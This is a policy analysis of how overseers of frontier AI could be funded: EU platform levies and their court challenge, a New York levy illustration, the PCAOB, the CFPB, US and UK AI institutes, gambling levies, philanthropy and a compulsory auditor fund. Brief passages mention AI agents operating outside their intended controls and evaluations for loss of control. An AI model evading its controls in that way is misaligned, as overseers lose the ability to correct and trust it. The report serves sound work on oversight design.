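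Amazon's online store had more than 180 million monthly users in the EU, but the company lost $2.7 billion in 2022, so its maximum fee was zero. Snap and Pinterest also lost money that year. Meta had an interest in complaining about the formula, but it correctly said that companies reporting a loss paid nothing, even if they had many users or took more work to supervise, and left others to cover their share.

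#### The court case

Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees in the EU's General Court. Among other things, they objected to how the Commission counted users. TikTok argued that someone who switched between a phone and a laptop could be counted twice. User numbers determined the fee, so an error in counting one service's users changed what every provider below its cap had to pay.

On September 10, 2025, the court annulled the decisions that set the fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It ruled that the Commission should have put its method for counting users in a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The Commission had put it in its decisions on individual companies. The court left the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgment became final while the Commission corrected this, so the companies did not get an immediate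 refund. The Commission called the error procedural and said it would adopt the method in a delegated act.

The ruling did not end the levy, but it shows how a few wealthy payers can tie up a regulator over the details of a formula. DFS could reduce this risk by defining "pro rata" in a formal regulation, after public comment, before it sends the first bill. DFS used a regulation for its charges on cryptocurrency companies.

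#### Why a profit cap suits AI badly

Tying the maximum fee to profit protects struggling companies, and in most industries it would exempt only a few. But AI developers can grow very large while losing money, because they spend heavily on computing. OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. Under the EU's formula, its maximum fee for the following year would have been zero.

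Suppose that in the New York illustration DFS divided the bill by AI revenue and applied the EU's cap, and that Companies C and D lost money. C and D would pay nothing, although they earn half of the AI revenue. Company A's bill would double to $9.6 million and Company B's to $2.4 million. If all four companies lost money, the levy would raise nothing, and the office would close unless taxpayers funded it.

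Because the cap is based on profit, it also lowers the maximum fee for a developer that spends its income on a bigger training run, even though the overseer then has a more capable model to check. A cap based on revenue would avoid this. At 0.05% of revenue, Company C could owe up to $20 million and Company D up to $5 million, so both would pay their full shares of a $12 million bill.

### The EU's AI regulator has no levy

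The AI Office is in the same department of the Commission that collects fees from online platforms, but the EU AI Act does not let the office charge developers for supervision. The EU's general budget pays for the office, so it competes with every other use of that money.

The AI Act includes some narrower fees. National governments may have to pay for advice from its panel of scientific experts, and companies pay notified bodies to assess certain high-risk systems. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the act included charges for assessments of some high-risk systems that the Commission would carry out itself. Those charges would be user fees for work done before a sale, so they would not fund continued monitoring of a frontier model after release.

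The AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but many of them work on research funding, robotics or helping businesses adopt AI rather than oversight, and only one of its units specializes in the safety of general-purpose models. In 2025 it also offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help evaluating risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Spread over three years, that would be about €3 million a year, roughly what continuous verification of one developer would cost based on Brundage and colleagues' estimates.

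Before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, members of the European Parliament were calling for more staff at its AI Office. Their case is stronger now that the office can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines, all of which require specialists whom developers would pay much more. A levy could pay for more people, computing power and outside experts, but it would not raise the EU's salary scales. Introducing one would require new legislation.

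Because taxes fund the AI Office, it has no large payer to keep happy and no fee disputes to fight in court, but its budget isn't tied to its workload. If the number of frontier models doubled, overseeing them would cost more, and the office would have to persuade EU institutions to increase its budget. A levy like the DSA's would let it include the added cost in the next year's bill to developers.

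### Charging the companies that banks depend on

Another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), may cover some AI developers sooner. It aims to keep banks, insurers and investment firms running when their technology fails. It lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. In November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Accenture. European officials said in December 2026 that the group may later include AI developers.

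One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each supplier. It can request information, inspect premises and recommend changes, and it can impose daily penalties on a supplier that refuses to cooperate with its requests or inspections. The suppliers pay for all of this, including the cost of outside experts. Each pays in proportion to its revenue, with a minimum of €50,000 a year.

DORA's fees fit AI developers better than the DSA's because DORA has no exemption for companies that lose money. An AI company with large sales to banks would pay even in a year it reported a loss. DORA's fees also recover the authority's full costs, so it can pass on the cost of an expensive investigation.

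DORA would pay for oversight of only a narrow set of problems. Examiners might ask whether a bank could keep operating if its AI supplier had an outage, or whether the supplier protects its systems against hackers. They would have less reason to investigate whether the model helps someone design a weapon. DORA could therefore add to general oversight of frontier AI but not replace it. An AI developer that sells little to financial firms would probably never be designated as critical.

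#### Choosing what to charge for

A levy could also depend on computing power, the number of models or the risk each model poses. Charging for computing power would be simple in principle, but a developer that found a way to train a dangerous model with less of it would pay less. Charging for each model might encourage a developer to release one large update instead of several smaller ones, which are easier to test.

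Riskier models take more work to oversee, so charging developers according to risk seems fairest. Banks in poor condition already pay the OCC a surcharge. But the overseer of frontier AI relies on developers to report their own incidents. If reporting an incident raised a developer's bill, the developer would have another reason not to report it.

A small minimum payment plus a share of AI revenue avoids most of these problems. Every covered developer would contribute, including those that lose money, and the largest AI businesses would pay the most. DFS would have to write rules for separating AI revenue from other income, and companies would argue about them. That trouble is worth accepting because the amounts at stake for each company are small compared with its revenue.

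### A handful of payers

Few companies meet both of the act's thresholds, so each will pay a large share of the office's income. In the New York illustration, Company C would provide 40% of that income if the levy were divided by AI revenue. By comparison, Washington Mutual provided at most 15% of its regulator's income.

As with the ECB's fees, the office would not lose income if a payer left, because DFS would divide the cost among the remaining large frontier developers. If Company C left, Company A's bill would rise from $4.8 million to $8 million, and Companies B and D would each pay $2 million instead of $1.2 million. The levy itself is unlikely to drive Company C away, because it would be giving up a large market to avoid a bill equal to 0.012% of its revenue.

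But the remaining companies would have a stronger reason to object to the office's spending. Four companies can coordinate much more easily than the thousands of firms that DFS already charges, and each would gain noticeably from a smaller office. The act gives them no vote on the budget, but they can lobby the legislature that approves it. They might also offer better cooperation in return for narrower rules or fewer questions.

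Publishing the budget, the formula and each company's payment would make this kind of pressure easier to see. The act requires DIGIT to publish the names of developers that have filed statements, but not what they pay. The legislature could also approve the office's budget for several years at a time, so that a critical report would not immediately lead to a dispute over the next year's funding.

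### What customers would pay

Developers can pass the levy on through higher prices. In the illustration, $12 million is 0.012% of the four companies' combined AI revenue of $100 billion, so a customer who pays $20 a month for a chatbot would pay about three cents more a year. Higher prices are therefore a weak objection to one state's levy, and it is reasonable for people who use AI to help pay for its oversight.

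Customers outside New York would pay too, because developers usually charge the same price nationwide. They would also benefit if New York's office found a fault in a model they use. If taxes funded the office instead, New Yorkers alone would pay for that benefit.

The objection becomes stronger if many states copy New York. Fifty offices with budgets of $12 million would cost $600 million a year, or 0.6% of the same AI revenue, and they would repeat much of each other's work. Developers would also pay their own staff to satisfy 50 sets of rules. The states could avoid much of this duplication by sharing one office or accepting each other's reviews. The RAISE Act already lets DIGIT accept reports that meet an equivalent federal standard, as long as the developer sends New York a copy.

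### The federal challenge

The Trump administration wants a single national policy on AI. Mondaq reports that in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Spangler reports that the order also created a task force to sue states. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation".

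The order does not cancel the RAISE Act. That would take a federal law overriding it, or a court ruling that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. The administration could argue that New York is interfering with a national market, since developers can't easily offer one model to New Yorkers and another to everyone else. The state can reply that its act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and that Congress has passed few laws in this area.

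A levy makes DIGIT's income depend on the law remaining in force. If a court blocked the whole act, DIGIT would lose both its duties under the act and the money for them. The act contains a severability clause, under which the rest stays in force if a court strikes down one part. A court could therefore cancel the levy but leave the reporting rules. Developers would then still have to send reports, but DIGIT could no longer charge them for reviewing those reports. DFS receives no money from the general fund, so the legislature would have to find another source.

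Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could delay hiring. If developers paid under protest, DIGIT might hesitate to hire permanent staff with money it might have to return. The EU avoided this problem because its court kept the annulled fees in force, but a New York office could not count on a court doing the same. The state could set aside part of each year's levy as a reserve, or promise to cover refunds from general funds, so that the office could start hiring before the courts ruled.

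## Which sources of money survive political and economic change?

Funding for an overseer can fail in three ways:

- The money stops. New York's AI office would lose its levy, for example, if a court struck down the law behind it.
- The money fails to grow with the work, so the overseer checks a smaller share of it each year.
- The money keeps coming, but the people in charge stop the work.

Of the four public overseers in the table, the accounting and consumer finance regulators get their money outside the yearly budget, while the two AI institutes depend on appropriations.

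| Overseer | Source of money | Earlier budget | Later budget | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Levy | $399.7 million (2025) | $350 million (2027) | −12% |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Federal Reserve | $785.4 million maximum (2024) | $445 million maximum (2026) | −43% |
| US AI center | Appropriation | $10 million (2024) | $10 million (2026) | None |
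| UK AI Security Institute | Appropriation | £66 million (2025–26) | £60 million (2026–27) | −9% |

The two regulators funded outside annual appropriations lost the most, even though Congress had designed their funding to keep them out of its budget fights. This does not show that appropriations are safer in general, because both regulators can punish companies and had powerful critics, while the AI institutes are small and cannot fine anyone.

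### The board that inspects auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the nonprofit that Congress set up after Enron to inspect accounting firms. Its money comes mainly from the accounting support fee, a levy authorized by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Each year the board submits a budget to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets and appoints the board's members. Once the SEC approves it, the board divides the fee among public companies according to their market value, and among brokers and dealers according to their capital.

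Public companies' share of the PCAOB's 2026 fee is $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. Companies split this total by market value, so one that made up 1% of the payers' combined value would owe about $2.8 million. A stock market crash would not reduce the total. The accounting firms that the PCAOB inspects pay it very little, so their leaving would barely affect its finances.

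In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and moved its work to the SEC, whose own budget Congress votes on each year. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not qualify for the procedure that lets budget bills pass with a simple majority, so the Senate dropped it. Congress could still try to abolish the board through an ordinary bill.

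The SEC was able to shrink the board without a new law by approving a 2026 budget 9.4% below the previous year's and a fee 18.4% lower. That left the board to cover about $56 million of its spending from other money, such as reserves. The board had proposed cutting its members' pay by 20%, but *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (CFO Brew, 2026) reports final cuts of 52% for the chair and 42% for the others. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, Atkins (2026) called the budget "an initial step". *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board has since set its 2027 budget at $350 million.

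SEC chair Paul Atkins has a reasonable argument for watching the PCAOB's funding closely. Auditor Liability Bulletin's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) reports that he said the board's fee "functions as a tax" on public companies. No elected official votes on how much the board spends. The PCAOB's chair will still earn about $323,000, which implies a salary of roughly $670,000 before the pay cut. Staff should fall only from 864 to 817 during 2026, so most inspectors will probably keep their jobs.

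The rules those inspectors enforce may change more than the number of inspectors. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board has proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. In August 2026, the board also planned to close the office that represents investors, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). A levy cannot prevent such changes if the officials who approve the budget also choose the people in charge.

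### A regulator whose director would not ask for money

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) checks how banks and other lenders treat their customers. Congress created it in 2010 and funded it through the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, rather than through yearly appropriations. Each quarter the bureau's director decides how much money is "reasonably necessary", up to a yearly maximum, and the Federal Reserve must transfer it.

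Lenders argued that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding violated the Constitution, under which only Congress can appropriate public money. The Supreme Court rejected this argument seven to two in May 2024, holding that a law meets the requirement if it identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it. The ruling protected the bureau from losing its money in court, but did not address what would happen if a director requested no money.

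In February 2025 the Trump administration put Russell Vought, the White House budget director, in temporary charge of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). He told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it already had more than $700 million. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Requests $145 Million in Funding After Court Order*, the bureau also halted its supervision and examinations that month. Lack of money cannot explain the halt, since the bureau had those funds.

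In July 2025 Congress lowered the maximum funding the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) could draw. American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* (2026) reports that the maximum for 2026 was $445 million, compared with $785.4 million in 2024. Congress had kept the bureau out of the annual budget process, but it could still change the funding formula by passing a law.

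#### The dispute over "combined earnings"

By law, the bureau's money comes from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". Since 2022 the Federal Reserve's interest costs had exceeded its income. In November 2025 the Justice Department concluded that "earnings" meant profits, and that the bureau therefore could not legally request money while the Federal Reserve was running at a loss.

Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected that reading on December 30. She ruled that the phrase covers everything the Federal Reserve earns before expenses, and noted that the bureau had drawn money without difficulty during the earlier years of losses, according to Banking Dive. Vought then requested $145 million for January to March 2026, though he said he still disagreed.

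The law's wording leaves some room for argument. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) argues that her interpretation raises a constitutional problem because it lets the bureau draw on money the Federal Reserve needs for its own costs. But the bureau's practice since 2011 counts against the administration, and other judges have agreed with Jackson. In March 2026 a California judge called the refusal to request money a "transparent attempt" to close the agency (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds*, 2026). By September three judges had ruled against the administration (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026).

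The courts have also protected the CFPB's staff. In June 2026, 15 months after the first order protecting them, an appeals court blocked an attempt to fire nearly two-thirds of them, according to *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026). A court can order a director to request money and keep employees on the payroll, but it would struggle to make them examine banks thoroughly.

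Congress could close part of this gap by making the transfer automatic. *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) describes a proposal to restore the bureau's money and guarantee it. *House Republicans debut CFPB reform package* (Heltman, 2026) reports that House Republicans instead want to move the bureau into the yearly budget. Supporters can point out that elected representatives would then decide each year how much money the bureau gets, but Congress could also close it in any year by not approving any money.

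### Two AI institutes on yearly budgets

#### The American center

Congress has kept the budget of the US government's AI testing center, part of the standards agency NIST, at about $10 million a year since fiscal 2024. The latest $10 million is part of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work, according to a letter from advocacy groups and companies published by ARI (2026). The center's full budget for a year would pay for 25 times the computing that METR used in its Hugging Face investigation, with nothing left for salaries.

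Politicians have praised the center more than they have funded it. In January 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). The White House had proposed cutting the center's parent agency by $325 million for fiscal 2026. House appropriators rejected that cut, MeriTalk reports, but the White House proposed further cuts for 2027.

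A draft federal bill would authorize $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the center in law. Without such a law, officials can change the center's purpose more easily.

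The AI Safety Institute began in 2023. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security risks and on defending American companies against burdensome foreign rules. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at the US center for AI safety were informally reporting to a White House office. The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The staff may still be testing models, and some results could be too sensitive to publish. But the public now gets less from the same $10 million, and outsiders cannot tell whether politics has affected the findings.

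#### The British institute

Britain has spent much more. Its AI Security Institute had £66 million for the financial year ending in March 2026 and lists more than 100 technical staff. A government spending plan, DSIT (2025), then allotted it £60 million a year until March 2030, enough to "maintain current operations". The department calls the figures a guide and can move money between programs, but even a provisional four-year plan helps an institute recruit people who could earn more at an AI company.

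A flat budget buys less each year as prices rise. With inflation at 2.5%, £60 million in the last year of the plan would buy what about £56 million bought in the first. The work is also growing, because newer models need longer tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the longest hacking tasks that models could complete 80% of the time, judging length by how long a skilled person would need. One recent model managed tasks of about 40 minutes when each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens, and about four hours when the limit was 50 million.

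The higher cap allows 20 times as much computing per attempt. If the price of a token halved, a full-length attempt would still cost ten times as much as one under the old cap. An institute that kept its old testing budget could therefore publish reassuring results simply because it had stopped its tests too soon.

In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If it spreads the money evenly over the three years to March 2030, the yearly budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the package to security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Appropriations can thus grow quickly when politicians are worried, but a government under financial pressure could use the same discretion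 to cut them after a few quiet years.

British ministers have also changed what the institute does. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, told Parliament that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other government programs covered. He also added a team to study criminal misuse. The change had a sensible purpose, since a small institute cannot study everything, but it also shows that oversight of a particular risk can end even when the overseer's budget is not cut.

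Public money does not remove all dependence on developers, either. The same October package included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, plus up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports a further £40 million for a unit that will monitor AI agents operating outside their intended controls. If the government comes to rely on the developers' credits for its biological defenses, it may be less willing to confront them over its other findings.

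### When contributions are voluntary

#### Why Britain replaced gambling donations with a levy

British gambling companies used to help pay for research on gambling harm, prevention and treatment through voluntary contributions. Their licenses required them to contribute, but no rule set a minimum. In 2005 Parliament gave ministers the power to impose a levy, but successive governments did not use it while the industry promised to pay more.

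The government gave several reasons for ending this arrangement. Some companies paid as little as £1 a year, so responsible competitors carried most of the cost. Charities and clinics could not plan around money that companies might reduce. Some patients were also uncomfortable with treatment funded by the industry, which was partly why NHS England announced in 2022 that its gambling clinics would stop accepting the money.

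Since April 2025, the gambling levy has charged licensed companies between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings. An online casino that keeps £500 million a year owes £5.5 million. Under the old system, it could have given as little as £1. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year, and public bodies now decide how to spend the money on research, prevention and treatment.

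The change hurt the organizations that relied on donations. GambleAware, the charity that had distributed most of the voluntary money, announced that it would close by the end of March 2026. Revenue from the levy can also fall, because it depends on the industry's income. If gambling income fell by a fifth, a £100 million levy would raise £80 million, even if people needed just as much treatment.

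Free credits and office space for AI evaluators resemble the gambling industry's old voluntary contributions, since each developer decides what to give. Frontier AI has far fewer companies than gambling, so if one developer stopped contributing, it would leave a much larger gap.

#### How dependent AI safety is on a few donors

Donations from foundations avoid direct control by developers but can disappear suddenly. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes by September 2022. The exchange collapsed that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honor many of its grants. Lawyers for the bankrupt exchange later investigated $6.5 million it had given to one AI safety group, so even money a nonprofit had already received was not entirely safe.

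The largest remaining funder is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, is another major donor. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021. Some of METR's donors work at Jane Street, which bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt FTX in 2024.

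These connections don't prove that donors influence anyone's findings, and several of the donors supported AI safety long before Anthropic existed. The financial risk is more certain. Suppose an evaluator with a $20 million budget gets $12 million of it from a foundation that holds half its wealth in AI shares. If those shares lose 60% of their value, the foundation's wealth falls by 30%. A matching cut to its grants would cost the evaluator $3.6 million, or 18% of its budget.

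Developers might be cutting their own safety teams at the same time, for the same reason. An evaluator could protect itself by holding a year's expenses in cash and asking donors to pay multi-year grants up front. Donors could help by selling some of their AI shares before they promise the money.

Philanthropy held up well against the political changes of 2025 and 2026. METR kept publishing while the US center went quiet, because no government official appoints METR's leaders or approves its budget. Donors can also respond to a new problem without waiting for a budget cycle. But nobody has a duty to replace a donor who loses interest.

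### Which source is open to which failure

| Source | When the money stops | When it fails to grow with the work | When the work stops anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | A court or legislature ends it | Officials hold down the budget, or the rate yields too little | Political appointees run the overseer |
| Transfer from the Federal Reserve | The director requests nothing | Congress lowers the maximum | The director halts examinations |
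| Appropriation | Congress fails to pass a budget, or cuts the program | Legislators repeat last year's figure | Ministers change the mandate or stop publication |
| User fee | The law expires, as the US device fee law will in September 2027 unless Congress renews it | Problems after sale generate no fee | The terms restrict money to other tasks |
| Philanthropy | A donor loses money or interest | Grants stay fixed while tests get more expensive | A developer ends the evaluator's access |
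| Vendor's own budget | Managers cut it | Managers put new products first | Staff ignore alerts, or managers overrule them |
| Insurer's inspections | The insurer excludes AI or loses the client | Premiums stay too low to pay for better tests | The insurer relies on questionnaires instead |

Levies that recover an overseer's actual costs, like the PCAOB's and New York's, best protect its funding in a recession. A levy set at a fixed percentage of revenue makes companies' bills more predictable, but the overseer's income falls when their revenue does.

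No source of money reliably protects an overseer from its own leaders. The CFPB stopped examining banks even though it had ample cash. Its employees and several outside groups could still sue, because the law gave the bureau duties as well as money. British ministers renamed and redirected the AI Security Institute without needing a vote in Parliament.

Laws can make such a stoppage harder to arrange and easier to notice by requiring a minimum number of inspections, setting a deadline for publishing the results, and giving the overseer's leaders staggered fixed terms. A missed deadline is much easier to prove in court than a lack of effort. Governments would still control appointments, so an overseer could meet every deadline with shallow inspections.

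## Can developers fund auditors without choosing them?

New York's levy will fund a public office, but a similar charge could fund private auditors. Developers would fund their own audits, but someone else would choose and pay the auditors. The Gujarat experiment combined assigned auditors, central payment and random re-checks, and it cut false reports by about 80%.

Proposals for frontier AI developers to fund auditors without choosing them differ mainly in whether developers must pay and whether they can still choose the auditor in practice.

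### Who would hold the money

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a voluntary fund. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, such as spending on data centers and chips, and foundations could also contribute. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an assessor, and select and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading developers, would bring the first members together and provide the initial money.

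The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so Congress should have agencies supervise private auditors rather than do all the testing themselves. But the industry fee would be "opt-in", so a developer that expected a bad audit could presumably stay out.

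*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed design. A law would require companies to pay. One body would decide which auditors qualify as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and a separately governed fund administrator would collect the money, assign the auditors and pay them. Neither the companies nor the auditors would help govern the administrator. All four writers belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so their field would benefit from the money.

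Brundage and colleagues list several possible payers besides insurers: regulators running a pool, businesses that use AI in high-stakes sectors, or the whole industry through a levy. An industry body or an independent organization could administer the levy, but an industry body would let developers choose their auditors collectively instead of individually.

#### Anthropic's position

*SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes at length from a policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. In the framework, Anthropic asks governments to provide money or arrange pooled funding so that evaluators remain "financially independent of any given developer". The framework would also require each developer to "engage" at least one qualified evaluator.

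That wording seems to let the developer choose its evaluator. If so, an evaluator paid from a pool can still lose its next job over an unwelcome report, and pooling the money would do little to remove the pressure to please the developer. That pressure would be weaker if whoever runs the pool also assigned the evaluators.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation, none of them about funding. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Amodei wants government agencies, or outside organizations they license, to test frontier models, and wants every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators. Taxes or a levy would probably pay for testing by agencies, but if licensed organizations did the testing, someone would still have to decide who hires them.

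### What 0.05% would raise

Koivula and Tlaie calculated that their proposed contribution would cost each company about $10 million to $50 million, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Spending has risen sharply since then. The table applies the same rate to forecasts that three companies gave investors in early 2026.

| Company | Forecast capital spending, 2026 | 0.05% of it |
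|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $200 billion | $100 million |
| Alphabet | $175 billion to $185 billion | About $90 million |
| Meta | $115 billion to $135 billion | About $63 million |

Together these companies would pay about $250 million a year. That is an upper limit, because some of the spending counted, such as Amazon's on warehouses, has nothing to do with general-purpose AI.

Even half of that would be far more than audits currently cost. If continuous verification cost $5 million per developer, in line with Brundage and colleagues' estimate, checking five developers would cost $25 million. The three companies could cover that with 0.005% of their capital spending.

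Capital spending is also a poor guide to who should pay. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from cloud companies, so the formula would charge them little for models that need a lot of checking. And a company that builds another data center does not necessarily create more work for its auditor. It would be better to work out what the audits cost and then divide the bill.

### How a compulsory fund could work

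Suppose a law creates a fund to audit five frontier developers. The example below follows Kalkar and colleagues' design but takes its fixed fees and re-check rate from Gujarat. The amounts are invented, except those based on estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

#### Collecting the money and approving the budget

Each fall the fund administrator proposes a budget, and a publicly accountable body approves it. Developers then pay in advance, so the administrator can sign contracts without waiting for payment. Kalkar and colleagues divide the money into five accounts.

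| Account | What it pays for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Continuous checks of five developers at $4 million each, plus ten reviews after releases or incidents at $500,000 each | $25 million |
| Protected reserve | Repeating a fifth of the core work ($5 million) and responding to incidents ($2 million) | $7 million |
| Shared methods and new auditors | Training, reusable tests and grants to new organizations | $4 million |
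| Public reporting | Compiling and publishing findings | $1 million |
| Administration and oversight | Assignments, security, appeals and financial audits | $3 million |
| Total | | $40 million |

The reserve matters because re-checks and investigations are the easiest work to cut when money is short. Under the proposal, written rules would specify when the administrator can spend the reserve, and neither the companies nor the original auditor could block the work.

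Each developer might pay a minimum of $2 million plus a share of the remaining $30 million, in proportion to its AI revenue. A developer with 40% of the group's AI revenue would owe $14 million, and one with 5% would owe $3.5 million. Kalkar and colleagues would instead base fees on the expected work, such as the number of model families and how much they change, with a sliding scale for companies of different sizes. Those fees would follow costs more closely, but companies would have more to dispute.

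#### Assigning an auditor

Auditors apply by submitting a plan for carrying out the audit. A committee first rejects plans that fall short on methods, expertise, staffing or security. Its members serve fixed terms and disclose their conflicts of interest.

Suppose four auditors apply to audit one developer. The committee turns down one because it owns shares in the developer and another because it could not keep the model secure. It then draws lots between the other two. The developer can object if it documents a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but not because the auditor has a reputation for being strict.

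Kalkar and colleagues would also let qualified applicants compete, including on price. Starting with a fixed fee seems safer, because nobody yet knows what a good audit costs, and the cheapest applicant may be planning to do less work.

#### Paying and re-checking

The auditor receives its $4 million in installments after collecting the data, after delivering evidence that others can inspect, and after submitting the final report. It earns nothing extra for a favorable conclusion or for finding more faults.

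Auditors who don't have to win clients may become lazy. As in Gujarat, an assigned auditor can still save money by cutting corners. Suppose it can save $1.5 million by skipping some tests. If the fund repeats a random fifth of all audits and always discovers the shortcut, honest work pays better only when getting caught would cost the auditor more than $7.5 million. Losing two more years of fees would cost it $8 million, which is barely enough.

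If a re-check finds only half of the shortcuts, the necessary penalty doubles to $15 million. The fund would then have to re-check more audits, or also stop assigning the auditor to other developers. Kalkar and colleagues would use quality reviews to help decide future assignments, so a good auditor would get more work. They would also make an auditor redo unsupported work at its own expense.

Re-checking an AI audit is harder than measuring a factory's emissions again. Brundage and colleagues point out that many evaluations rely on unpublished prompts or particular settings, and that small differences can change the results. Developers also update models during a test. The law would therefore have to require auditors to hand over their prompts and settings, and developers to keep the tested version available until the re-check is finished.

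Even then, a second team could confirm that the first had run its tests properly and still disagree about how dangerous the model was. The fund should punish auditors for missing or invented work, but not for an honest difference of judgment. Otherwise auditors would learn to report whatever they expected the next team to report.

#### Rotating auditors and publishing their findings

After three years, the auditor moves to a different developer. Koivula and Tlaie also recommend rotation, because a long relationship can make an assessor dependent on the company. The drawback is that each new team has to learn how the developer's systems work. The fund could stagger the changes so that only one or two developers get a new auditor in any year.

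The developer and the body that oversees auditors receive the full findings, and a regulator or court can receive them where necessary. Kalkar and colleagues would give the public an assurance statement and anonymized findings combined from several audits. With only five developers, the public could learn little about any one of them from combined findings.

Anthropic's framework is better on this point because the evaluator would publish its own review of the developer's risk report, explaining whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. A compulsory fund could adopt that rule without adopting Anthropic's approach to choosing evaluators.

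### Are there enough auditors?

In a letter opposing a California auditing bill, the state Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". These groups have a commercial interest in avoiding audits, but there is a shortage of auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research had 15 to 20.

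The fund in the example could probably find enough people. If half of its $25 million for core work went to staff, at $400,000 each including overhead, it would employ about 31 of them. Covering more than frontier models would be much harder. Kalkar and colleagues also want independent checks of high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and each kind of use would need its own experts.

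A shortage of auditors also weakens the design's incentives. If only two organizations can do the work, assigning audits by lot makes little difference, and the fund can hardly dismiss one of them for a bad audit. The proposers would address this mainly by paying to train auditors and help new organizations enter the field. Kalkar and colleagues would also let specialists work together on an audit, with one organization responsible for the result. Brundage and colleagues think the field could already provide broad coverage at their lower levels of assurance, but not at the highest ones.

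A voluntary fund might lose some of the best candidate auditors. METR refuses money from AI companies, and might also refuse money from a fund that those companies chose to pay into. But it accepts public money, so it might accept money from a compulsory charge, which is closer to a tax.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, questions whether a private audit market is necessary. It says government assessment could be faster and more independent, because there are only about five frontier developers. This is a serious alternative, since a government team would not need lotteries, bids or rotation between firms. But it would need competitive salaries and protection from political interference, which the US government's AI center currently lacks. Private auditors would give the public another source of assessments if officials stopped publishing theirs.

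### What if a developer refuses access?

Paying into a fund does not oblige a developer to give an auditor access to its model. Assigning auditors makes this problem worse in some ways, because a developer is likely to share less with an auditor it did not choose.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure testing environments and encrypted analysis, so that developers can give access without handing over their models. They also want a protected way for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. But a voluntary fund can impose few sanctions. It could expel the developer, but the developer might already want to leave.

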